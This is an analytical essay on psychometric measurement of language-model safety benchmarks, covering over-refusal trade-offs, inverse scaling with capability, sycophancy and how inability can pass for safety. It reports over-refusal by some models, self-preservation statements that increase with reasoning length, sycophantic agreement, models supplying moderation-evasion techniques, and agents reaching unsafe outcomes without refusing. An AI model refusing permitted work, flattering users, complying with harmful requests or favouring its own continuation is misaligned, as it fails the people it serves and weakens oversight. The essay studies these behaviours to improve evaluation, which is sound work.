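| Item | θ = −2 | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls throughout | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Falls throughout, re-keyed | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
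| Peaks in the middle | 0.07 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Peaks in the middle, re-keyed | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.93 |

If the chance of refusal always rises with strictness, the curve for an item that records only whether the model refused won't peak. A peak requires at least three kinds of response, with the desired one between the other two. Suppose a novelist asks for a scene about a character picking a lock. The benchmark gives 1 to a scene without working instructions, and 0 to both a refusal and a scene that includes them. A very lenient model fails by including the instructions, and a very strict one fails by refusing. Re-keying the item, which swaps the 1s and 0s, would give credit to both failures.

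Psychologists who measure attitudes have long used ideal-point models, also called unfolding models, for such items. Someone who thinks a speed limit should stay as it is will agree with a statement saying so, while people who want it higher or lower will disagree. In these models, the chance of agreement falls as a person's position gets further from the statement's in either direction.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, adapted this idea to language models. They argue that more capability generally helps, whereas a propensity, such as caution, can be too strong as well as too weak. Their two-sided logistic model multiplies a rising curve by a falling one:

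P = A × σ(a_l(θ − b_l)) × σ(a_u(b_u − θ))

Here b_l and b_u are the lower and upper limits of the range in which the model tends to succeed, and a_l and a_u are the slopes at those limits, both positive. The factor A scales the curve so that it reaches 1 at its peak. In the version that they use, both slopes start from the same value a. With r as half the width of the range, they set

a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1 / σ(a′r)²

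and use a′ for both slopes. This makes the curve steeper when the range is narrow, and keeps the probability at each limit close to one half. The peaked item in the table follows this formula with limits of −1 and 1 and a = 1, so r = 1 and a′ = 2.72.

The ordinary 2PL is the special case in which no amount of the trait is too much. Then b_u goes to infinity, the second σ becomes 1, and the formula reduces to σ(a_l(θ − b_l)). If instead no amount is too little, b_l goes to minus infinity and only a falling curve remains. On a scale of refusal strictness, a harmful request would have only a lower limit, a harmless request only an upper limit, and the novelist's request both.

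Estimating two limits for every item from the responses would require testing many language models. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instead had GPT-4.1 read each item and set its limits using a written rubric. This also fixes the direction of the scale, which responses alone can't do. They tested preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion and the tendency to make confident claims about things one doesn't know. One item offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, and a model can fail to choose it by being too cautious or too reckless.

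They pushed six families of language models in both directions on each trait. The trait levels they estimated on one benchmark predicted behavior on held-out tasks, and combining propensities with capabilities predicted success better than either did alone. None of the four traits is refusal strictness, so these results don't show that any refusal item has a peaked curve.

### Telling harmful requests from harmless ones

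A second trait can make a harmless request seem to have a peaked curve, much as memorisation can make a copyright item seem to dip. Models differ in how readily they refuse and in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two with signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions. They call the ability to tell the requests apart d′, and the threshold for refusing c. A lower c means a stricter model. Rearranged, their formulas are

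P(refuses a harmful request) = Φ(d′/2 − c)

P(answers a harmless request) = Φ(d′/2 + c)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape as σ. Both probabilities rise with d′. A change in c raises one and lowers the other.

Suppose a lenient model has d′ = 1 and c = 0.5, a moderately strict one has d′ = 3 and c = 0, and a strict one has d′ = 1 and c = −0.5. Their chances of answering a harmless request are 0.84, 0.93 and 0.50, so the item's curve peaks in the middle when plotted against strictness. The peak appears because the middle model has better judgement, shown by its higher d′. If all three models had d′ = 1, the chances would be 0.84, 0.69 and 0.50, and the curve would fall as strictness increased. If the strict model instead had d′ = 4, its chance of answering would be 0.93, and the item would no longer seem to fall with strictness. Items that depend on two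 traits in this way need a multidimensional model, because neither re-keying nor a two-sided curve would describe them correctly.

One way to tell the two situations apart is to change a single model's strictness and see how its answers change. Gupta and Tanwisuth did something close to this by giving 13 language models the same requests under different system prompts. All 13 had a lower threshold for refusing, c, when the prompts put refusal first (average 0.30) than when they put answering first (average 0.55). At d′ = 2.4, near the average in their data, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise the share of harmful requests refused from 74% to 82% and lower the share of harmless requests not refused from 96% to 93%. More explicit instructions also made the models stricter without reliably improving d′.

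These figures depend on an automated judge that processed each reply without the request. It agreed with one human rater on 69% of 105 sampled replies, and most disagreements were over replies that offered safe partial help. The analysis also counts a clarifying question as a non-refusal, so a model can pass a harmless item without answering it.

### Do recent models escape the trade-off?

A good model should refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. In the signal detection model, the chance of passing each kind of item rises with d′, which makes d′ a better candidate than strictness for what a safety score should measure. But a single scale fitted to a set of refusal items doesn't necessarily measure d′, because it reflects whatever differs most between the models in the sample.

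In 2024, stricter models tended to refuse more harmless prompts as well as more harmful ones. *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* reports that the first version of the OR-Bench paper gave a Spearman correlation of 0.878 between the two kinds of refusal across 25 models. The later conference version gives 0.89 across 32 models. Both kinds of refusal also rose when Cui and colleagues instructed four models to be helpful and safe. With that instruction, GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and 55 on harmless ones. OR-Bench-Hard exaggerates how often models refuse harmless requests, because Cui and colleagues selected prompts that models had refused.

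Some models were already exceptions that refused harmful prompts without refusing many safe ones. The last GPT-3.5 Turbo release and a later GPT-4 Turbo release each refused 12.7% of the safe prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, but the GPT-4 family was much better at refusing harmful prompts. On XSTest, GPT-4 refused all but one of the unsafe prompts and fully refused only 6.4% of the safe ones.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, argue that needless refusals and harmful replies to harmful prompts are nearly independent failures. Across 21 open-weight models, the rates of the two failures correlated at −0.03. A strict trade-off would make this correlation strongly negative. Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both on OR-Bench, at 0.80% and 0.16%.

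Much of the independence comes from one Hindi-oriented model, Airavata, which refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still gave harmful replies to 11.7% of the harmful ones. Without Airavata, the OR-Bench rates that Al Hasan and Biswas list correlate at about −0.38. The rank correlation is about −0.3 even with Airavata included. A trade-off therefore remains, though it is far weaker than the one Cui and colleagues found. Noisy scoring may hide part of the trade-off, because the study's two judges agreed closely on refusals (r = 0.99) but not on harmful replies (r = 0.36).

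Newer models seem better at telling safe and unsafe requests apart. Gupta and Tanwisuth estimate a d′ of 3.02 for Gemma 4 31B and 1.79 for the older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B, using the same 850 requests. With c = 0, a d′ of 3 would mean handling about 93% of each kind of request correctly. Their estimates for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are 3.14, 2.88 and 4.08, but these are based on only 28 to 30 requests. The researchers also compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, but only eight of those were unsafe, so one or two unusual prompts could change the models' order.

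Models still differ in strictness despite better judgement. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), recent models consistently refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of the XSTest prompts in the screening, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless requests. The results on JBB, which has about 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, suggest that the trade-off persists. The three models that refused 9% or 10% of the harmless requests refused 92% to 96% of the harmful ones, while the three that refused 3% to 5% of the harmless requests refused 70% to 83% of the harmful ones. Six models are too few for a reliable correlation, and the counts leave out requests that a separate classifier blocked. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' much larger sample, which includes models from 2026, the correlations with OR-Bench-Hard are still strongly negative.

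A model can improve on both harmful and harmless requests at once, at least slightly. *OPIUM* (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B with a standard refusal vector. The share of HarmBench requests that got a harmful reply fell from 32.5% to 14.1%, but full answers to harmless requests also fell, from 56.3% to 38.4%. The paper's modified method raised full answers to 61.3% and left harmful replies at 27.5%. Both figures are better than the original model's, but most of the standard vector's reduction in harmful replies was lost.

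Anthropic reports that, in its own tests, Claude Opus 5 combines high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests with one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. It also reports very low over-refusal for Claude Fable 5 on requests related to Anthropic's usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. But according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the independent tester Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

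Some of these refusals come from safeguards outside the model. In the *Door-in-the-Face* screening, Opus 5 itself refused 6.2% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, and a classifier blocked another 17.4%. Counting both will place Opus 5 much higher on the strictness scale than counting only the model's own refusals.

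## On which safety items do more capable models behave worse?

More capable language models most clearly do worse on questions about dangerous knowledge, where not knowing the answer counts as the desired response. The evidence on harmful requests is mixed. Some model families refuse them less often as the models get larger, while others refuse them more often. Across many families, models that reason better refuse slightly more often.

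The horizontal axis of the response curve is now capability instead of refusal strictness. Some researchers measure capability by scores on reasoning benchmarks, and others by a model's size, its release date or the length of its reasoning. An item's curve can rise with one of these measures and fall with another.

### Reasoning and safety across 16 benchmarks

The broadest comparison is *BenchMIRT* (2026), a benchmark audit by the non-profit AI institute Ai2. Ai2 fitted a multidimensional IRT model to the answers of 100 open-weight language models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks measure general reasoning, and the other ten are the safety suite for Ai2's Olmo 3 models. The fitting used no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. Ai2 found two main traits, which it calls general reasoning and safety, and found the same two when it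 repeated the analysis from scratch. The table gives each safety benchmark's published correlation with the two traits.

| Benchmark | What earns credit | General reasoning | "Safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Correct answers to questions that invite stereotypes | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| XSTest | Refusing unsafe prompts, answering safe ones | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| WildGuardTest | Safe replies to adversarial prompts | 0.40 | −0.87 |
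| ToxiGen | Not producing toxic sentences | 0.40 | −0.32 |
| HarmBench | Not complying with harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| JailbreakTrigger | Refusing disguised harmful requests | 0.27 | −0.91 |
| Do-Anything-Now | Refusing disguised harmful requests | 0.20 | −0.88 |
| WildJailbreak | Refusing disguised harmful requests, answering harmless ones | 0.14 | −0.90 |
| StrongReject | Giving no useful help with harmful requests | −0.16 | −0.84 |
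| WMDP | Not giving the correct answer to questions about dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

Taken literally, the last column means that models with more "safety" do much worse on nearly every test of refusal, but the accompanying text states the opposite. Either the benchmark scores or the fitted axis must be reversed. It matters which, because if the scores were reversed, HarmBench's 0.32 would mean that better reasoners comply with harmful requests more often.

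ToxiGen's scores suggest that the fitted axis is backward. Ai2 gives the average score as 92% and calls the benchmark fairly saturated. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report that describes the safety suite, 100 is the safest possible score on ToxiGen, and all but one of the models listed scored at least 97. An average of 92% is therefore consistent with higher scores being safer, as they are on every benchmark in that suite. Fitting an item response model would not reveal a backward axis, because responses alone don't determine the axis's direction.

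The general reasoning axis correlates at 0.97 with MMLU-Pro, so the signs in its column are correct. The signs in the last column, for safety, need reversing. After that correction, HarmBench correlates with safety at 0.90 and WMDP at −0.21. The six reasoning benchmarks correlate with safety at between 0.00 and 0.41, so the better reasoners in this sample were not less safe overall.

Only WMDP scores clearly fall as general reasoning improves. With 100 models, StrongReject's correlation of −0.16 is consistent with no relationship. HarmBench scores rise, but general reasoning accounts for only about 10% of their variation, and a 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.13 to 0.49.

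BBQ is much more like an ability benchmark. One of its questions, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, tests for age bias but also requires a model to keep track of who did what. Performance on harmless requests may rise with capability too. In WildJailbreak, performance on the 250 harmless prompts was more closely associated with general reasoning than with safety, unlike performance on the 2,000 harmful ones.

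The reasoning trait was fitted to all 16 benchmarks, so WMDP and BBQ helped define the trait they correlate with. The trait therefore differs from capability measured without safety items, though its 0.97 correlation with MMLU-Pro suggests that the difference is small. The sample also includes no models released after March 2025.

### Questions about dangerous knowledge

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Each has four options and one correct answer. When evaluators use WMDP as a safety benchmark, they score the error rate, so a model that answers more questions correctly gets a lower safety score. Suppose a question has the curve used earlier for a multiple-choice item, with a discrimination of 1.5 and a floor of 0.25 for guessing. The chance of a correct answer rises from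 0.39 at θ = −1 to 0.86 at θ = 1, so the chance of a wrong answer, which is the desired response, falls from 0.61 to 0.14.

A model can therefore get a high WMDP score in several ways. Random guessing scores about 75%. A refusal also earns credit, and under the scoring rules in *Olmo 3*, so does an answer that the software can't read. A low score shows that a model knows the material and will answer multiple-choice questions about it, but not that it would help someone build a weapon.

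The tables in *Olmo 3* can be used to check the trend within model families. They include ten pairs of models, each pairing a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters with one of 32 or 70 billion. Each score is the mean of three runs.

| Benchmark | Pairs in which the larger model scored higher |
|---|---|
| StrongReject | 9 of 10 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts | 7 of 10 |
| BBQ accuracy | 7 of 10 |
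| HarmBench | 6 of 10 |
| XSTest | 6 of 10 |
| WMDP | 0 of 10 |

On WMDP, the larger model scored lower in all ten pairs, by between 4.3 points (Apertus) and 25 points (the DeepSeek-R1 models). If size made no difference, this would happen about once in a thousand tries. That figure overstates the certainty because it treats the pairs as independent, and at least half of them are versions of Qwen. The direction still agrees with BenchMIRT.

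StrongReject results differ depending on how capability is measured. Scores rose with model size in nine of the ten pairs, but had a weak negative correlation with reasoning across the 100 models in BenchMIRT. The two samples contain different models, and comparing sizes within a family removes some of the differences between developers.

Whether the larger model does worse can also depend on which score is used. BBQ has a separate measure of bias on questions that give too little information to answer. By this measure the larger model was more biased in seven of the ten pairs, even though accuracy also rose in seven. The increases in bias were only 0.4 to 2.7 points, and seven out of ten could easily be chance. Still, the claim that BBQ results improve with capability is safe only for accuracy.

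### How the idea of inverse scaling developed

TruthfulQA, published by Lin, Hilton and Evans in 2022, is an early example. The largest models of the time were generally the least truthful on its 817 questions, which tend to elicit common misconceptions. McKenzie and colleagues then ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and described the 11 winning tasks in 2023.

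Wei and colleagues tested those tasks on models trained with about five times as much compute. Only four of the 11 still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance followed a U-shaped curve, getting worse with model size and then recovering. A decline across the model sizes available in one year may therefore reverse in larger models.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability. They warned that a developer could therefore present ordinary capability gains as progress in safety. TruthfulQA scores were among those that rose, so the 2022 finding that larger models scored worse did not hold for the later models they tested.

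The other early findings have also changed. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which larger models showed more social bias on BBQ. BBQ accuracy now rises strongly with reasoning ability, although the separate bias measure leaves some doubt. Gema and colleagues also reran tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize on models that reason before answering, and found little decline as the reasoning got longer. That result concerns reasoning length, so it doesn't settle whether larger models still do worse on the four remaining tasks.

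The *Safetywashing* finding fits BBQ well but refusal benchmarks less well. In the BenchMIRT data, the tests of harmful and disguised requests correlate with general reasoning at −0.16 to 0.40, so capability alone would not have produced high scores on them.

### A fall with size in the Gemma-3 family

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) reports the clearest recent fall in safety on harmful requests. Deniz and colleagues suspected that fixed safety tests had become too easy and too familiar, so they built a system that generates new prompts. For safety, the system starts from reports of real AI incidents and existing collections of adversarial prompts, and also produces reworded variants. The final test has 1,768 prompts. A language model judges whether each reply is safe, counting both refusals and harmless answers as safe. The table compares four sizes of Google's Gemma-3 on the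 new tests and on an existing leaderboard of fixed tests.

| Gemma-3 size | Unsafe replies, new prompts | Safe score, fixed tests | Harmless requests answered, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 6.2% | 93.3% | 96.3% |
| 4B | 8.6% | 92.5% | 99.6% |
| 12B | 15.6% | 92.4% | 99.6% |
| 27B | 14.5% | 92.2% | 99.7% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the safety rate falls by 8.3 points on the new prompts and 1.1 points on the fixed tests. With this many prompts, chance is unlikely to explain the 8.3-point drop. The small recovery between 12B and 27B could easily be chance.

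In one example, a user asked how someone might word posts about an eating disorder so that moderators don't remove them. The 27B model listed techniques for evading moderation and explained why each one works. The 1B model gave general advice about phrasing, which the judge counted as safe. Deniz and colleagues noticed that the larger model often added an ethical warning and then supplied the harmful content anyway.

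The last column of the table shows that the larger model also refuses fewer harmless requests, which complicates the claim that it behaves worse. With these figures, the signal detection formulas from the previous section give a d′ of about 3.3 for the 1B model and 3.8 for the 27B model, while c rises from about 0.1 to 0.8. By this rough calculation, the larger model is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones but much less inclined to refuse. The estimate for the 27B model is fragile because the model answered 99.7% of the 684 harmless prompts, refusing only about two. Even so, scores fall with size on the harmful items and rise on the harmless ones. Knowledge also improves with size, as the share of replies without a false answer in the test of factual questions rose from 46.4% at 1B to 85.6% at 27B.

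These results need caution for two reasons. The main results list the 27B model as 85.5% safe, but an appendix table comparing automated judges lists it as 13.5% safe under the main judge and 75.5% under a second one. That table includes no smaller Gemma-3 models, so it can't confirm the trend. The Gemma-3 models also seem to have answered a different mix of prompts from the other models, based on the breakdown by type of harm. The other models' cybersecurity figures fit a total of 151 prompts, but no whole number of failures out of 151 gives the 12B model's failure rate of 22.88%. A total of 118 fits all four Gemma-3 sizes. Comparisons among the Gemma-3 models should still be fair, but comparisons with other families are less certain.

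Other model families don't follow the pattern. Qwen 3.5's rate of unsafe replies stayed between 0.9% and 1.4% from 4B to 122B. OpenAI's two open-weight models improved with size, from 2.9% at 20B to 0.6% at 120B. In the Llama 3 family, the 70B model was less safe than the 8B one, but the trend didn't extend to the 1B and 3B models.

The new prompts may also exaggerate differences between models. Deniz and colleagues selected prompts partly for how well they separated a panel of older Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and gave this the most weight of their four criteria. Prompts chosen this way are good for detecting a fall in safety, but not for estimating how large that fall would be on ordinary requests.

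### Why the fixed tests showed so little

Saturation hides part of the Gemma-3 trend, as it does on other refusal benchmarks. Averaging hides more of it, because the fixed safety score combines seven tests of whether a model refuses harmful prompts with two that use moderation software to check its output for harmful language.

Across the panel, model rankings on the nine-test average had almost no relation to rankings on the new prompts (Kendall's τ = −0.02). Rankings on the seven refusal tests alone agreed fairly well with those on the new prompts (τ = 0.67). Deniz and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the two moderation tests, which correlate negatively with the new prompts. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero on its own, but adding both tests to the average is clearly enough to remove the agreement. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family, for example, were safe on 98% or 99% of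 the new prompts but scored only about 42% on one of the moderation tests.

A combined safety score could therefore stay flat or fall as models become more capable because of a few tests on which more capable models score lower. An evaluator studying capability would need to plot the refusal and moderation tests separately.

### A decline in one large Qwen model

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, tested 19 reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The test has 1,128 harmful queries, spread evenly over six kinds of harm and three levels of risk. It combines ten measures into one score. Four of them measure exposure to harm, such as how dangerous an answer is and how easily someone could carry it out. The other six measure "safety awareness", such as whether the model recognises the user's intent early in its reasoning. The overall score is

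Overall safety = 0.5 × (1 − risk exposure + safety awareness)

In the DeepSeek-R1 series, the score rose at every step, from 33.8 at 1.5B to 51.4 at 671B. In the Qwen3 series, it rose from 37.1 at 0.6B to 76.4 for a 30B model, then dropped to 54.0 for the largest model, at 235B. The answers themselves got worse, so the drop isn't an artefact of the unusual combined score. Between the 30B and 235B models, answer risk rose from 3.2 to 20.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the share of answers without an explicit refusal rose from 29.5% to 79.6%.

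Gao and colleagues conclude that safety improves with scale up to a threshold and then declines, which they attribute to an overgeneralised tendency to help. The evidence for a threshold is a single model, the 235B, and it depends on how one measures size. The 235B model uses only 22 billion of its parameters for each token, and the 30B model only 3 billion. When models are ordered by the parameters in use, the 235B model falls between the 14B model, which scored 71.0, and the 32B model, which scored 69.8. That makes it an outlier in the middle of the range rather than the start of a decline at the top.

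The two series also differ in how their models were trained. DeepSeek made the smaller R1 models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of the 671B model, so their steady rise reflects both size and differences between the starting models.

### Newer generations

Release date is a poor stand-in for capability, because developers change their safety training from one release to the next. *Olmo 3* reports safety scores that fell between releases and others that rose. The HarmBench score dropped from 90.8 for Gemma 2 27B to 71.4 for Gemma 3 27B, while the score for the 32B Olmo Think model rose from 73.5 in version 3.0 to 89.7 in version 3.1. The Olmo model's score on disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak also rose, from 25.6 to 71.7, but its score on the harmless ones fell from 99.7 to 92.3.

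*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) measures sycophancy, the tendency to please a user at the expense of honesty, across three generations of Google's Gemini. Its 350 prompts include false premises, demands for praise, and requests to endorse something unethical that the user has already done. Keough gave them to eight model variants with no safety instruction, a simple one, or an elaborate one, and collected 8,830 replies. A Gemini model scored each reply from 1 (no sycophancy) to 5 (enthusiastic agreement).

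Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average sycophancy score of 1.94, worse than the 1.71 of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. In generation 3.0 the order reversed, with Pro at 1.46 and Flash at 1.53. Sycophancy also didn't fall steadily from one generation to the next. Without any safety instruction, the average score rose from 1.90 in generation 2.0 to 2.64 in generation 2.5. Across all three conditions, the best generation 3.0 model scored 1.42, almost the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash at 1.43.

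The rise between generations 2.0 and 2.5 is large and persisted under repeated resampling. The difference between Pro and Flash in generation 3.0 is small, and the judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the models tested. A judge from another company, DeepSeek V3, gave somewhat lower scores overall. Keough also compared the judge with five human raters, but one was Keough and three were family members.

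### Longer reasoning

Varying how long a single model reasons isolates one aspect of capability, because its size and training stay fixed. Gema and colleagues gave models different reasoning budgets, such as none, 1,024 or 4,096 tokens. Their safety-relevant items came from 15 existing tasks that ask about inclinations such as self-preservation. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more self-preservation. Other models showed different patterns, and the researchers say only that longer reasoning may amplify tendencies specific to each model. The items measure what a model says about itself, which may differ from what it would do.

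Evidence conflicts on whether reasoning makes models handle harmful requests less safely. Users can turn reasoning on or off in the same Qwen3 model. Gao and colleagues found that turning it on made the smallest and largest Qwen3 models riskier and the mid-sized ones safer, but the tables in *Olmo 3* show the mid-sized ones getting worse.

| Model | Reasoning | HarmBench | StrongReject | Do-Anything-Now |
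|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Off | 74.2 | 83.5 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | On | 74.0 | 73.4 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | Off | 77.3 | 86.9 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | On | 67.3 | 79.3 | 59.0 |

The largest drops are on Do-Anything-Now, which disguises its requests with a well-known template for bypassing safeguards. Disguised requests could explain part of the disagreement, since many SafeRBench queries are plain. They can't easily explain the 32B model's ten-point drop on HarmBench, where most requests are direct. The two studies also used different judges.

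Comparisons between separately trained models are harder to interpret. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) examined 12 versions of the 7B Olmo 3 model from different stages of training. On SORRY-Bench, the final reasoning version gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of prompts and the final ordinary version to 3.9%. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the figures were 15.3% and 9.8%. Both versions were far safer than their base model, which gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of prompts on SORRY-Bench and 35.4% on AILuminate. The two versions had different training data and objectives, so the paper doesn't attribute the gap between them to reasoning alone.

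*DeepSight* (2026) compared the average scores of reasoning and ordinary models on text safety tests and found almost no difference. The reasoning models were slightly ahead in two of the six categories (0.78 versus 0.76 and 0.63 versus 0.61). The averages pool different models, so a loss in one family could cancel a gain in another.

### From falling averages to falling items

All of these results are averages over many items, so they don't show which items caused the decline. Gemma-3 1B failed 6.2% of the prompts and Gemma-3 27B failed 14.5%, so the prompts that only the larger model failed make up between 8.3% and 14.5% of the total. At 14.5%, the larger model would have passed every prompt that the smaller one failed, and behavior would have improved with size on 6.2% of the prompts. On at least 79.3% of the prompts, both models gave a safe reply.

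Some of the changes on individual prompts will be due to chance, and two models, or even all four Gemma-3 sizes, are too few to draw a response curve. Testing each item would require dozens of models from different families, each with a capability score from separate reasoning benchmarks. An evaluator could then group the models by that score, as in a rest-score table, and see where the share of desired responses drops as capability rises.

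A benchmark whose average rises needs the same check. HarmBench's correlation with general reasoning is 0.32, which is low enough that many of its items could still fall. Its copyright questions are likely to be among them, because stronger models may have memorised more text. Ai2 found that these questions relate more to general reasoning than to safety, but doesn't report whether scores on them rise or fall with it. A correlation near zero could also come from a curve that rises and then falls, like the humped item in the rest-score example. The overall scores of the Qwen3 series are weak evidence of such a shape.

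## Why would capability make the desired response rarer?

A language model can score worse on a safety item as it becomes more capable without becoming more willing to cause harm. A harmful reply takes ability as well as willingness, so a weak model may score as safe because it can't do what the user asked. Safety training may also lag behind capability, more capable models may understand and follow harmful requests better, and judges may misread replies. Several of these causes can affect the same item, but each leaves different evidence in the replies.

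### Inability that counts as safety

On most harmful-request items, a model fails only if it tries to comply and succeeds. The chance of the desired response is therefore

P(desired) = 1 − P(tries to comply) × P(able to comply)

where the last term is the chance of success once the model tries. Here are three imaginary models.

| Model | Tries to comply | Able to comply | Desired response |
|---|---|---|---|
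| Weak | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Middling | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Strong | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.905 |

Willingness to comply falls at every step, but the chance of the desired response follows a U-shaped curve, dropping from 0.91 to 0.58 before recovering to 0.905. The curve falls wherever ability grows by a larger factor than willingness shrinks. From the weak model to the middling one, ability grows sevenfold while willingness shrinks by only a third. Ability can't rise above 1, so willingness matters more among strong models.

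*The Side Effects of Being Smart* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 19 models that accept images. Each of its 2,676 items combines several images with a text prompt, and a model can recognise the harmful meaning only by working out how they fit together. One automated judge labelled each reply harmful or safe, and a second sorted the safe replies by how the model had avoided harm. The table shows the results for three of the models, converted to shares of all replies.

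| Model | Harmful | Refusal | Misunderstanding | Harmless but unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.5% | 2.1% | 24.9% | 26.6% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 87.6% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 76.2% | 0.5% | 8.1% |

The share of safe replies falls from 53.5% to 12.4%, then rises to 84.8%. If only refusals counted as safe, the three shares would be 2.1%, 0.1% and 76.2%, and the initial fall would almost disappear. Almost all of the LLaVA replies scored as safe were not refusals.

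The way Chen and colleagues built the benchmark probably deepens the dip in the middle. They kept an item only if Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a mid-sized model, had given a harmful answer, so models with similar abilities were likely to fail too. But this selection doesn't explain why LLaVA hardly ever refused.

Models differ in much more than ability. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave the same ten models 296 harmful requests in English and six other languages, and let the models retrieve a web page before answering. In a separate test, the four small models (3 to 14 billion parameters) correctly stated the harmful goal of 99.2% of the English requests, but of only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

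When the small models retrieved the page, 64.3% of their replies were harmful in English and 52.7% in those four languages. They refused about 25% of the time in both cases, but the share of replies with no usable answer rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. With copyright requests excluded, the rate of harmful replies stayed roughly level on requests that the models understood (67.9% in English and 71.0% in the other languages) and fell on those they didn't (from 63.8% to 53.7%). This is good evidence that inability can look like safety, although the counts of refusals and failures came from an automated audit, and no human checked its labels.

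A model's poor skills in a language don't always lower its rate of harmful replies. In the four proprietary models that Nawal and colleagues tested, harmful replies rose from 46.5% in English to 60.7% in the same four languages, and the share of refusals fell. A model can be less likely to refuse in an unfamiliar language but still have enough skill to comply.

### Giving in to wrong hints

Ability may also affect sycophancy. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, gave models math problems with a wrong hint. On the 100 longest problems in GSM8K, GPT-3.5 never followed the hint and GPT-5.1 followed it 8 times. Chang attributes this to the skill a model needs to build a plausible argument for a wrong answer.

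If so, the weak model should give in more often when the problems are easier. Chang tested this on a broader and easier set of 500 problems. The table shows how often each model gave in on each set when a second model checked its reasoning and could send it back for another try. Each range covers the results with three different checkers.

| Problems | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
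| 100 longest | 0% | 0–1% | 3–4% |
| 500 easier | 24–32% | 0.2–1.2% | 0.2–0.4% |

The more capable model gives in more often on the hard problems, while the weaker model gives in more often on the easier ones. GPT-3.5 gave in on 68% of the easier problems when asked for a direct answer without the checking procedure.

The pattern fits the inability explanation but doesn't prove it. GPT-3.5 may have lost track of the hint in a long problem, for example. It answered 57 of the 100 hard problems incorrectly, and its working in those cases could be checked for failed attempts to reach the hinted number, but Chang doesn't report doing this. The results also conflict with another row of the same table, which puts GPT-3.5 at 0% on the easier problems under the checking procedure. Chang doesn't explain the conflict.

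### Agents that never refuse

If a model always tries to comply, the formula becomes P(desired) = 1 − P(able to comply), and the curve must fall as ability rises. Scores on WMDP's questions about dangerous knowledge fall for much the same reason. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) reports a case close to this, in which coding agents acting in the physical world never refused a task or asked for confirmation. GPT-6 Astra reached an unsafe outcome in 72.2% of episodes at low reasoning effort, 75.0% at medium and 94.3% at high. These percentages are consistent with about 35 episodes per setting, so the first increase may be a single episode, but the second is harder to attribute to chance.

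Evaluators can sometimes measure attempts and successes separately. In one condition of *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases and completed one in 41%. These rates correspond to an ability of about 0.5 in the formula, but the estimate is rough because they come from different simulated environments.

### When a weak model really does refuse

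A weak model's low rate of harm can have causes other than inability. Zhang and colleagues found that Grok models gave more unsafe replies in English than in languages with less training text. Failure to understand those languages explained little of the difference. An audit found incomprehension in only 2.2% of replies, and correcting for it changed the unsafe rate by less than 1%. The unsafe rate in English remained 6 to 9 percentage points higher than in the other languages.

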